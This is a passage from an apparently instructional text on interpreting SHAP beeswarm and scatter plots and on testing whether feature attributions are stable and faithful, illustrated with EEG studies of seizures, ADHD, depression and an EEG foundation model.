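*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the SHAP beeswarm plot with a model that used US health survey data to predict deaths over 20 years. Each feature has its own row, and each person has one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the feature's SHAP value for that person, so dots to the right of zero mark people for whom the feature raised the model's output. Dots with nearly the same SHAP value pile up vertically, so the row is thicker where values are common. A dot's colour shows the value of the feature itself, from blue for low to red for high.

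According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the software shows ten features by default and puts the one with the largest mean absolute SHAP value at the top. If a model uses 80 band powers, the default plot therefore doesn't give most of them their own row.

Thickness and colour are scaled separately for each row. shapiq, a package that adapted its plotting code from SHAP's, sorts the dots in a row into 100 bins and scales the piles to fill the height of that row. A thick patch in one row may therefore contain far fewer dots than an equally thick patch in another. The package also gives the lowest feature value in each row the bluest colour and the highest the reddest, so one epoch with a huge muscle artifact can make every ordinary gamma power value look blue.

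### Sample entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity

*XGBoost Classification of Epileptic EEG Using Nonlinear Dynamical Features and SHAP* (Lu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) includes a beeswarm plot for a model that recognises seizures. The top two features both measure how irregular a signal is.

Sample entropy is low when patterns in a signal keep repeating. To compute it, we compare every pair of short stretches of $m$ consecutive samples. A pair matches if each sample in one stretch is within a tolerance $r$ of its counterpart in the other. Let $B$ be the number of matching pairs, and let $A$ be the number that still match when both stretches are one sample longer. Then

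$$\text{SampEn} = -\ln\frac{A}{B}.$$

Lu and colleagues used $m = 2$ and set $r$ to 0.2 times the segment's standard deviation. The sample entropy is 0.22 if 80% of the pairs that match for two samples also match at the third, and 1.61 if only 20% do.

Lempel–Ziv complexity counts how many new patterns appear as we read through a signal. The first step replaces each sample with 1 if it is above the segment's median and 0 if it is below. The algorithm then reads from left to right and ends a piece as soon as that piece has not occurred before. With $C$ pieces in a sequence of length $N$,

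$$\text{LZC} = \frac{C \log_2 N}{N}.$$

For example, the alternating sequence 0101010101010101 has only three pieces, because everything after the first 0 and the first 1 repeats what came before. Its complexity is 3 × 4 / 16 = 0.75. The less regular sequence 0110100011100101 splits into seven pieces (0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010 and a final 1), which gives 1.75. Values above 1 are normal for sequences this short, while the values for long random sequences approach 1.

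Neither measure depends on the overall size of the voltages. If we multiply every sample by ten, the tolerance $r$ grows in proportion and each sample stays on the same side of the median. A low value therefore reflects a repetitive waveform, even though seizures usually have large voltages too.

### The seizure plot, row by row

The recordings come from a public collection at the University of Bonn, which contains 500 single-channel recordings of 23.6 seconds each. Two hundred are scalp EEG from five healthy volunteers. The other 300 come from electrodes inside the skulls of five people with epilepsy, with 200 recorded between seizures and 100 during seizures. Lu and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell these three groups of recordings apart using nine measures of irregularity and related properties. They tested the model on 150 ten-second segments from recordings not used in training.

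A model with three classes computes three scores, each with its own SHAP values. The published plot explains the seizure score.

| Part of the plot | Meaning in this study |
|---|---|
| Row | One of the nine measures |
| Dot | One ten-second test segment |
| Horizontal position | Change in the raw seizure score, compared with the average over the training data |
| Colour | The measure's distance from its training average, in standard deviations |
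| Leading rows | Sample entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity |

In the rows for sample entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity, low values tend to lie to the right of zero and high values to the left. In this model, a segment with an unusually repetitive waveform therefore gets a higher seizure score. This makes sense because the seizure recordings contain long runs of similar spikes and slow waves.

The plot shows the size, direction and spread of each measure's contributions in this model, for these 150 segments, against this background. Lu and colleagues used interventional SHAP with the training data as the background, and about 40% of that data was healthy scalp EEG while only 20% came from seizures. A neurologist monitoring a patient with implanted electrodes would want to know how a seizure differs from the same patient's EEG between seizures, and a plot that used that EEG as the background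 could look quite different.

A dot to the right of zero also doesn't guarantee that the feature made a seizure more probable, because the model converts its three scores into probabilities by comparing them. If low entropy raises the seizure score by 0.5 but the between-seizures score by 1.0, the probability of a seizure can fall.

As for effects in the body, Lu and colleagues warn that the plot is not evidence that low entropy causes seizures.

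### Ranking by mean or by maximum

Suppose we explain 100 cases. Feature A adds 0.10 to the output in every case. Feature B adds 1.6 in five cases and nothing in the other 95. The mean for B is 5 × 1.6 / 100 = 0.08, so A comes first in the default order. If we rank by the largest absolute value instead, B comes first.

| Summary of the SHAP values | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.10 | 0.08 |
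| 95th percentile of absolute values | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.35 |

The documentation for SHAP's scatter plot suggests the 95th percentile as a more robust choice than the maximum, which can depend on a single outlier. But a single case can also change the percentile a lot. In this example, the percentile falls between the zeros and the values of 1.6, and the usual interpolation gives 0.08. If B were active in six cases instead of five, its 95th percentile would be 1.60.

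The right summary depends on the purpose. Feature B matters in only 5% of epochs, but it may be exactly what a detector of rare seizures needs. Feature A is less useful than its rank suggests, because it adds the same amount to every prediction and so can't help separate these cases from one another. This can happen when all the explained cases differ from the background in the same way, for instance because a different amplifier recorded them. The problem is visible in the standard deviation of A's SHAP values, which is zero. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend a closely related summary, the variance of a feature's SHAP values.

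The beeswarm plot makes the difference between A and B obvious whichever order we choose. A's dots form one column just to the right of zero, while B has a large pile at zero and five dots far to the right. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, see this as the plot's main advantage over a bar chart, which combines an effect's strength and how common it is into one value. In their model of mortality, many medical tests had long tails to the right and none to the left. Extreme results could greatly raise a person's predicted risk, but no result could lower it by nearly as much.

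Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-From-Disagreement*, also object to ranking by the mean, because a feature may have large SHAP values even when its high and low values appear on both sides of zero. They propose a single score that combines the mean absolute SHAP value with measures of how consistently a feature's value goes with its contribution. This score favours features that are easy to describe, so a feature that the model relies on heavily would score lower if its effect depended on other features. They chose the weights in the score using one advertising data set, so there is little reason to use the same weights for EEG.

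### Ten thousand dots from 20 people

If 20 patients contribute 500 epochs each, every row of the plot has 10,000 dots, but those dots come from only 20 independent patients.

Suppose a feature has an absolute SHAP value of 1.0 in every epoch from two patients and 0.05 in every epoch from the other 18. The plot contains 1,000 dots far from zero. They look like a common pattern but come from only two people. The mean over all epochs is 0.145, with a very narrow 95% confidence interval if we treat the epochs as independent.

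A better method averages within each person first. If $\phi_{pe}$ is the SHAP value for epoch $e$ from person $p$, who has $n_p$ epochs, then that person's average is

$$m_p = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{e=1}^{n_p}|\phi_{pe}|,$$

and global importance is the mean of $m_p$ over the people.

| Unit of analysis | Number | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 10,000 | 0.145 | 0.139 to 0.151 |
| People | 20 | 0.145 | 0.01 to 0.28 |

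The mean stays the same because everyone has the same number of epochs, but the interval is more than 20 times as wide. With such uneven values, even the wider interval is only rough. A bootstrap is often better: it draws 20 people at random with replacement, keeps all the epochs of each person drawn, recalculates the mean, and repeats this a few thousand times. Listing the 20 people's averages would also help, since their median is only 0.05.

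When people have different numbers of epochs, averaging over people instead of pooling epochs also changes the mean. If one patient has 5,000 epochs and the other 19 have 500 each, that patient has about a third of the weight in the pooled average but one-twentieth in the average over people.

When each person has one label, as in diagnosis, averaging a feature's signed SHAP values over that person's epochs shows how the feature moved their mean score. In seizure detection, the label changes between epochs, so it is better to average each patient's seizure and non-seizure epochs separately. If five of a patient's 500 epochs contain seizures, and a feature adds 1.6 to the score in those five and nothing in the others, its average over all 500 is just 0.016.

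A second beeswarm plot can show one dot per person, coloured by that person's average feature value. With 20 dots in a row, readers can see whether an effect comes from two patients or from nearly everyone.

Each row of Lu and colleagues' plot has 150 dots, from at most ten people. The researchers split the data by recording, so the same people could appear in both the training and test sets. Features that identify a person would help the model separate patients from healthy volunteers, but not a patient's seizures from the periods between them. Lu and colleagues also used only one split and reported no confidence intervals, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A confidence interval based on variation between people would still treat the model as fixed, so it would not show how much the feature ranks can change when researchers retrain the model.

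### Right and wrong predictions look the same

The dots don't show whether a prediction was correct. The seizure study's model classified 140 of the 150 test segments correctly, and the dots for the other ten are unmarked in every row.

The plot also doesn't show whether another model would have done better. The published plot describes the boosted trees, which were the least accurate of four models on the same split. They reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a random forest, 96.1% for multinomial logistic regression and 97.5% for a support vector machine. These differences are small and come from one split. Lu and colleagues kept the boosted trees partly because SHAP can explain them efficiently.

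Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide a more extreme example in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. Their guide for clinical researchers includes a beeswarm plot from a model of heart disease, in which low and high values of one ECG measure, the slope of the ST segment, fall clearly on opposite sides of zero. The model had no test set, but readers could not tell this from the plot. The text says so openly, because the plot was only meant to demonstrate the method.

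One remedy is to draw correct and incorrect predictions in separate panels. If low sample entropy also pushes the wrongly classified segments towards "seizure", the plot may show why the model raises false alarms.

### Interactions and redundancy

A SHAP value combines a feature's own effect with its share of the effects it has jointly with other features. Feature A's 0.40 in the seizure example from the background section was such a mixture, but a model that simply added 0.40 for feature A would produce a dot in the same place.

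Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to separate a feature's main effect from its interactions with other features. For feature A, the main effect is 0.30 and the interaction with B is 0.10. In their medical example, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk of death more for younger people than for older ones. In a beeswarm plot, the points for all these people have the same colour and spread out along the row, but the row doesn't show that age explains the spread.

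Redundancy between features is just as hard to see in a beeswarm plot. A feature in a low row may carry almost the same information as one at the top. Five of the nine features in the seizure study are entropies, and several others also describe irregularity, so they probably overlap a good deal. The trees' built-in importance score, which counts how much each feature improves the splits, was relatively high for Lempel–Ziv complexity, dispersion entropy and permutation entropy, while SHAP ranked sample entropy and Lempel–Ziv complexity first. Some disagreement is normal because the two methods calculate different things, but overlapping features make it more likely. Lu and colleagues did not retrain the model without particular groups of features, so their results can't show how much each group adds.

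Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP cannot generally distinguish features that work together from features that repeat each other. They suggest training an additive model on the same data, in which each feature contributes through its own curve, without interactions. If this model is as accurate as the complex one, SHAP values are probably an adequate summary. In their test with photographs of birds, a neural network identified 65.0% of species correctly and the additive version only 33.2%, so the SHAP values must have left out a lot.

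The seizure study includes a version of this check. Its multinomial logistic regression, which is additive in its raw scores, was more accurate than the boosted trees. This suggests that the task needs few interactions, although the trees may have learned some anyway. The check is also only a rough guide because Enouen and Liu's proof concerns conditional SHAP, whereas the seizure study used interventional SHAP.

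### Colour and hidden dots

Enouen and Liu also object to the plot's use of colour. Each row is a graph of SHAP value against feature value, flattened onto the SHAP-value axis. Colour shows the feature value instead, and people judge colour less precisely than position. Enouen and Liu consider this worst when the SHAP value rises and falls repeatedly as the feature value increases.

A beeswarm plot can obscure the shape of even a simple relation. Suppose the seizure score jumps when sample entropy falls below 0.8. The row would have two separate piles, one blue and one red, so a reader might guess that there is a threshold but couldn't tell from the colours that it lies at 0.8. The colours in Lu and colleagues' plot represent standardised values, so a reader would also need the training mean and standard deviation to convert them back to entropy.

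They also object to the red and blue colour scale. Other SHAP plots use red for contributions that raise the output and blue for those that lower it, so readers may confuse a high feature value with a positive contribution. A scale with two contrasting colours also suits quantities with a natural midpoint, which most features lack. Enouen and Liu recommend plotting the full curves. Failing that, they would remove the colour or report only the variance.

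Removing the colour seems too drastic. Without it, Lu and colleagues' plot would show that sample entropy affects the seizure score but not that low values raise it. Changing the colour scale is easier, and Padmanabhan and colleagues use one that runs from purple to yellow. They add that colour doesn't show clinical context, since a "high" cholesterol level may reflect good control in a patient on statins. Similarly, high delta power in an EEG is normal in deep sleep but can be a warning sign in someone awake.

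A crowded plot can also hide dots, because SHAP draws them fully opaque by default. Wang and colleagues show a real example, drawn with the SHAP software, in which blue dots covered many red ones on the negative side of zero, so high feature values seemed always to raise the output.

SHAP's documentation page *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* describes the dot version as an exact representation of the data because it uses no smoothing. That is fair for a plot with 150 dots per row, such as the one in the seizure study, but it can't be true of 10,000 opaque dots in a row less than a centimetre high, because there isn't enough space to keep dots from hiding one another. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Enouen and Liu tested how often readers draw the wrong conclusion, so the size of the problem is unknown.

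Wang and colleagues offer two replacements for the beeswarm plot. The first uses bubbles to represent groups of similar cases, which reveals hidden cases, but the bubbles may shift sideways as the software packs them together. The second is an area whose height gives the exact number of cases at each SHAP value and whose colour blends their feature values. An equal mix of very low and very high values can therefore look the same as a group of medium ones, which is also a problem with violin plots coloured by the average feature value. For repeated EEG epochs, a plot with one dot per person avoids both crowding and blending, but it doesn't show how the contributions vary within a person.

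### Scatter plots

A SHAP scatter plot, also known as a dependence plot, shows one feature at a time, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. This makes thresholds and curves easier to see than in a beeswarm plot, where colour represents the feature's value. For example, the scatter plot for Lundberg and colleagues' kidney disease model showed predicted risk starting to rise at a systolic blood pressure of about 125.

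Scatter plots can also become crowded. The SHAP documentation suggests making the dots smaller and more transparent. The software also adds a grey histogram along the bottom to show where data are sparse.

Because position now gives the feature value, colour can represent a second feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* coloured a plot of blood pressure by age, which showed that high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. For the seizure model, a researcher could plot sample entropy and colour the dots by Lempel–Ziv complexity. If segments with the same sample entropy have different SHAP values, and their colours vary with those values, the two measures probably interact. A separate plot of one measure against the other would show how much they overlap.

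SHAP's documentation attributes vertical spread to interactions, which is correct for exact interventional values but not for every kind of SHAP value. In the two-electrode example from the previous section, the model used only the first electrode, but the conditional SHAP value for a given reading at that electrode still changed with the reading at the second. Sampling error in KernelSHAP and explaining probabilities instead of log-odds also spread the dots.

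A model with 80 features would need 80 scatter plots, which few readers would look at. The beeswarm plot helps researchers choose a few features to show in scatter plots, as long as they also check for features with rare but large effects. In a study with repeated epochs, colouring at least one version of each scatter plot by person is useful because if all the dots beyond an apparent threshold have the same colour, that part of the curve describes a single patient.

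## Testing whether an attribution is stable and faithful

SHAP values that pass the additivity check can still be unstable or unfaithful. A feature ranking is stable if it stays much the same when researchers repeat the analysis with another random seed, other training participants or a new background sample. An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model computes. A program that always ranked electrodes alphabetically would be stable but unfaithful. If retraining changes what the model computes, exact SHAP values can describe both versions correctly and still rank the features in opposite orders.

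### Repeating the analysis

What a repetition can establish depends on what the researchers change.

| What changes | What agreement shows |
|---|---|
| Background epochs, redrawn from the same population | The background sample is large enough |
| Random seed, with the same training data | The ranking is not an accident of one training run |
| Training participants, as in cross-validation | The ranking does not depend on a few people |
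| Data set, laboratory or equipment | The ranking carries over to other recordings |

Replacing a background of patients with one of healthy controls changes the comparison that the SHAP values describe, so it is not a repetition in this sense.

*Benchmarking EEG feature families for ADHD research in children and adolescents* (Sanchis, García-Carrasco and colleagues, November 2026) repeated its explanations across different sets of training participants more thoroughly than is usual. The researchers used EEG from participants aged 6 to 18 playing two games that test attention. In one, Attention Robots, 51 of the 123 participants belonged to the ADHD group. The researchers tried 216 combinations of feature set, epoch length and classifier, and fitted 15 models for each through three rounds of fivefold cross-validation with whole participants held out.

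The best combination used boosted trees and measures of connectivity between channels. Its mean AUROC (also called AUC) was 0.773, with a 95% interval from 0.692 to 0.854. This interval is not adjusted for picking the best of 216 results. At a threshold of 0.5, the combination correctly classified 56% of the ADHD group and 86% of the others. In the second game, the median AUROC over all combinations was close to 0.5 at each of the three levels.

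Sanchis and colleagues then used interventional TreeSHAP to explain the held-out epochs for five procedures in the Robots game, with one epoch per training participant as the background. The procedures covered three types of tree model and overlapping sets of features. Beta coherence between electrodes F4 and AF4 had the highest overall attribution in all five. It also passed feature selection and ranked in the top ten in all 15 fits of each procedure, although its exact rank varied.

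This is good evidence that tree models trained on these recordings depend on F4–AF4 coherence, but weaker than 75 fits might suggest. All the fits drew on the same 123 people, and any two training sets from one round of cross-validation share three-quarters of their participants. The researchers also chose the five procedures after seeing how well they predicted. Before each fit, their software kept one feature, chosen by a fixed rule, from each group with rank correlations of 0.95 or more. This stops near-identical features from replacing one another in the importance rankings between fits, but it also means "F4–AF4 beta coherence" may stand for several similar measures. The two electrodes are also neighbours, so volume conduction contributes to their coherence.

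The leading features in the second game were less consistent. At the first level, the top feature was a measure of signal irregularity at P3, but it was selected in only 8 of 15 fits. An average over all fits can hide this. A feature with an importance of 0.06 in three fits and zero in the other twelve averages 0.012, the same as a feature with an importance of 0.012 in every fit. Sanchis and colleagues therefore report how often each feature was selected as well as its attribution. They varied the background in only five pilot analyses, so the benchmark offers little evidence on whether attributions stay stable when the background changes.

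### Why retraining reorders correlated features

Suppose alpha power at O1 and alpha power at O2 carry almost the same information about drowsiness. Boosted trees are added one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on O1, it removes most of the errors that O2 could have corrected, so later trees gain little from O2. With another random seed, the first tree may split on O2 instead, and the SHAP ranking of the two features reverses. The two models may predict equally well, and TreeSHAP describes each model correctly.

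Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two features can come out in a different order in different models from the same training procedure. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first greater importance, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties.

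The proof starts with two trained models, one that gives O1 more importance than O2 and one that does the reverse. A complete ranking must rank one electrode above the other, say O1 above O2. If the ranking is stable, it must keep that order for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model must put O2 above O1, so a complete ranking cannot be both stable and faithful.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with the Lean proof checker. A single fixed ranking cannot match two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so the result depends mainly on the premise that real training produces both orders. They argue that it must if the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and that the training procedure treats them alike. Each order is then equally likely, so they call the ranking a coin flip.

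Real electrodes are rarely interchangeable, since one may lie closer to the source or have better contact with the skin. If O1 ranks first in 80% of training runs, two runs disagree about the order 32% of the time, compared with 50% if both orders were equally likely. The paper also acknowledges that one step of the argument is informal, namely that two correlated features almost never have exactly equal importance. Its simplified model of boosted trees conflicts with this, because it always leaves two of three interchangeable features tied. The gap looks easy to repair, because the theorem only requires both orders to be possible.

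The numerical predictions are less reliable than the theorem. In the simplified model, the feature that the first tree uses ends up $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as a feature that has correlation $\rho$ with it. Caraker and colleagues compared this ratio with how often real boosted trees split on each feature.

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, trees of depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
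|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula greatly exaggerates the imbalance at high correlations, which matter most for neighbouring electrodes. The paper adds a fitted correction and describes its bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. Retraining the model a few times gives a better estimate for any particular data set.

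As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over them. The number of models they recommend is

$$M = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

rounded up, where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.02, this gives 11 models. For two interchangeable features $\Delta$ is zero, so no number of models can separate them and researchers should report a tie.

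Averaging SHAP rankings across seeds also changes what they describe, from a single model to what the training procedure tends to produce. The averaged ranking suits a researcher looking for candidate EEG markers. A hospital that wants to audit the one model it has installed needs that model's SHAP values, even if another seed might have produced very different ones.

### Comparing explanation methods

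Researchers can also apply several explanation methods to the same model. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, did this with a convolutional network that distinguished 70 adults with major depression from 70 healthy adults. The network received two-second epochs from 19 channels and classified 91.4% of held-out people correctly. The study compared five methods:

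- DeepSHAP, with 40 random training epochs as the background.
- Integrated Gradients, which works in small steps from a baseline signal, like GradientExplainer in the motor imagery study.
- Grad-CAM, whose heat maps highlight time points.
- Occlusion, which sets a short stretch of one channel to zero and measures the drop in the predicted probability.
- Permutation, which shuffles one channel across epochs and measures the same drop.

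Šarčević and Frid compared the channel rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of channels and −1 when they disagree on all of them. The 19 channels form 171 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on about 86. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had a tau of 0.93, so they agreed on about 165 pairs. DeepSHAP's tau with the other methods was only 0.36 to 0.44, so it agreed with them on about 116 to 123 pairs.

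The agreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM is weaker evidence than it seems, because the channel rankings probably came from two versions of nearly the same calculation. Grad-CAM locates important moments but not electrodes, so the researchers supplemented it with a method that multiplies each reading by its gradient. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies each reading by an average of gradients.

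DeepSHAP's disagreement with the other methods is also hard to interpret because the methods did not all explain the same epochs. The study applied DeepSHAP to 4,000 test epochs, which could include wrongly classified ones, and Integrated Gradients to 4,000 true positives, but does not specify the epochs for the other three methods. Some of the difference between the rankings may come from the choice of epochs, and some from the baselines, since DeepSHAP compared each epoch with real EEG while occlusion replaced signals with zeros. Permutation also used real EEG but agreed closely with Integrated Gradients (0.89), so the baseline alone probably does not explain DeepSHAP's disagreement.

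Another clue is how evenly each method spread importance over the channels. The Gini coefficient measures this and is zero when every channel has the same importance. DeepSHAP had the lowest value, 0.185, against 0.216 to 0.234 for the others, so it spread importance most evenly. The paper incorrectly describes the low value as a more concentrated distribution. When channels are nearly tied, small errors can easily reorder them.

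Sarpong and Commey offer a general explanation for such disagreements. In their account, an attribution method depends on up to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for sharing credit inside a network. Two methods that differ in these choices can both be right about different questions. A useful comparison must therefore keep as much as possible the same, including the epochs, the output score, the baseline and the way of averaging over time.

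Agreement between methods that work differently makes an error in any one of them less likely, but it doesn't show that the highlighted channels are related to the illness. In the depression study, the methods jointly favoured T6, O2 and F4. However, the men in the patient group were on average nine years older than the healthy men. If the network were responding to age, five methods that explained it correctly would also agree.

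### Deleting parts of the signal

A deletion test removes the parts of a signal that an attribution ranks highest and records how the output changes. If the model depends on those parts, the predicted probability should fall faster than when researchers remove parts at random. Many studies also repeat the test with the lowest-ranked parts first. The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting curves,

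$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(q_i^{\text{lowest first}} - q_i^{\text{highest first}}\bigr),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of the explained class after $i$ removals. Suppose that removing the top three channels one by one lowers the probability to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while removing the bottom three lowers it to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The gaps are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, so the score is 0.52. A score near zero means that the order made no difference.

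*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* tested seven attribution methods on two networks and three EEG data sets, which covered imagined movement, responses to errors and driver drowsiness. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT (which DeepSHAP builds on) did better than random maps. Removing less than a tenth of the readings, in the order these methods ranked them, brought the average probability below 0.2. Saliency maps, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random maps.

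A linear model shows why. If the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes it by $w_1x_1$. The successful methods report $w_1x_1$, while the others report only the weight $w_1$, which stays the same even when $x_1$ is already zero and deleting it has no effect. The test also somewhat favoured the successful methods, because the researchers deleted readings by setting them to zero, the same value that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used as their baseline.

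Good average results did not guarantee a good explanation of every epoch. The map for one misclassified epoch gave CP3 the highest contribution, but removing CP3 raised the probability of the predicted class from 0.60 to 0.98. The paper recommends printing test results beside each individual map so readers can reject maps like this one.

Exact SHAP values can also score poorly in a deletion test. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a rhythm is present at either of two electrodes and 0 otherwise. When both have the rhythm and the baseline has none, each electrode has a SHAP value of 0.5. Deleting either electrode alone leaves the output at 1 because the other still has the rhythm. The SHAP values are correct, but they include each electrode's effect when the other is missing, whereas the deletion test starts from the complete signal. Volume conduction spreads the same activity over many electrodes,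 so EEG researchers should expect such results and also delete neighbouring electrodes together.

### Altered signals and class differences

As with missing features in SHAP, the model may react to whatever replaces the deleted signal. The predicted probability can then fall because the signal was damaged rather than because information was lost. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same size helps, because those cause similar damage.

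The damage can also affect one class more than another. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) tested five attribution methods on four data sets of non-medical signals, altered in six standard ways. With one network and one data set, three of the better methods had clearly positive degradation scores for many cases in one class, while their scores for the other class clustered around zero. Baer and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate the replacement values with one class. If it associates zeros with class 0, replacing any part of a class 0 signal with zeros leaves the prediction unchanged, even when the attribution is right.

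One proposed adjustment subtracts half the difference between the two classes' average scores from the overall average score. When both classes have equally many cases, the result is the score of the worse class. On one data set, a form of SHAP for neural networks had an average score of 0.149 with zero replacement. The adjustment reduced it to 0.000, which implies that one class scored about 0.30 and the other scored zero.

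With a seizure detector, replacing parts of a seizure epoch with a flat signal may lower the seizure probability sharply, because a flat signal looks more like quiet background EEG than like a seizure. Doing the same to a quiet epoch may have almost no effect. If 95% of the test epochs are quiet, the average score will be close to zero and a good attribution will appear to have failed. Reporting each class separately, with at least two kinds of replacement signal, reveals the problem.

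A global ranking may also be less faithful than one computed for each epoch. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, ran removal tests on an emotion classifier, using EEG from 15 people who each attended three sessions. They ranked features, frequency bands and electrodes either by their relevance to the individual epoch or by their average relevance in the training data. Many components remained relevant in a new session, but relevance also depended heavily on the individual input. A mean absolute SHAP value, even if accurate as an average, can therefore be a poor guide to which features matter in a new epoch.

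### Tests with a known answer

All these tests have to work without knowing the correct explanation. With simulated EEG, researchers can add a signal to chosen electrodes, train a network to detect it and check whether the attribution highlights those electrodes. However, if simulated volume conduction carries a rhythm from P3 to its neighbours, the network may learn to use a neighbour, and a map that leaves out P3 could be right. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by explaining a simple hand-written formula, whose exact SHAP values are easy to calculate.

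The answer is occasionally known for real recordings as well. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) studied LaBraM, an EEG foundation model pretrained on 2,500 hours of recordings. They explained it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer. They chose LRP partly because it did well on older kinds of network in a 2023 comparison on simulated EEG by Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal.

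For the check, they trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats from EEG alone. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp and is strongest at the electrodes closest to the heart. The closest electrode in their cap was Iz, low on the back of the head. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, and in every training run the relevance was concentrated at Iz.

LRP therefore found the right electrode in a case where one electrode was clearly best. But the sign of the relevance reversed between runs, so Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues interpreted only its size. This means their maps cannot show whether an electrode pushed the output up or down. The result also does not validate SHAP, which would need its own test on the same task. Any group with simultaneous EEG and ECG recordings could run this test.

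The next analysis used a public data set in which people clenched a fist, or imagined doing so, after a target appeared on the left or right of a screen. Three of five fine-tuned models performed near chance on new people, as did the models trained in other ways. Many of these near-chance models had high relevance at electrodes around the eyes. The two successful models, with balanced accuracies above 70%, relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, which lie closer to brain areas associated with eye movements than to the areas that control the hands.

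Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues conclude that even the successful models may have used signals related to eye movements. To test this, they retrained the model 20 times with each of three sets of electrodes.

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only the ten suspected electrodes | 63.5% |
| All except those ten | 58.4% |

The ten electrodes carry much of the useful information, which supports the relevance maps. It is less certain that this information comes from eye movements, since face and jaw muscles also affect these electrodes. Eye movements are a weaker explanation still for the unsuccessful models, because a glance towards the target should look much the same in everyone and so help with new people. Models that fell to chance on new people may instead have memorised something else near the eyes, such as individual patterns of blinking. Still,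 the same suspicion arose over F7 and F8 in the earlier motor imagery study, and here the researchers followed it up with an experiment.

A deletion test on the best model gave further support. Removing up to ten channels in the order given by each trial's own LRP map changed the model's score by 0.804 on average, compared with 0.052 for a random order. Using a single order based on the average map changed the score by 0.393. As in the emotion study, the average map worked, but much less well than the individual maps.

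The same paper shows how much harder interpretation is without a known answer. Models that predicted emotional arousal in virtual reality repeatedly relied on electrodes over the sensorimotor cortex, at the top of the head. Participants reported their feelings by moving a thumb, so the models may have detected thumb movements. But participants also used these movements to report how pleasant their feelings were, and the models that predicted pleasantness did not rely on the same electrodes. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues present the pattern only as a hypothesis, which is sensible because balanced accuracies were around 55%.

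### What SHAP values cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether attributions can show if a model's output would rise or fall when a feature increases slightly. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency property. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

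A feature's SHAP value alone does not show whether the model's score would rise or fall if the feature increased. In an invented example, two models use only alpha power, and both give a seizure score of 0 at the baseline, where alpha power is 0. The first model's score rises steadily, passing 0.30 at an alpha power of 20. The second model's score climbs to 0.60 at 10 and then falls steadily, passing 0.30 at 20. For an epoch with an alpha power of 20, alpha power has a SHAP value of 0.30 in both models. If alpha power increases to 21, the first score rises to 0.315 and the second falls to 0.27.

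Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Someone who guesses "rising" with probability $p$ will be right about a share $p$ of rising models and $1-p$ of falling ones, so the two rates add up to 1. In a sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes most neural networks, no rule based only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. A positive SHAP value therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to it. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

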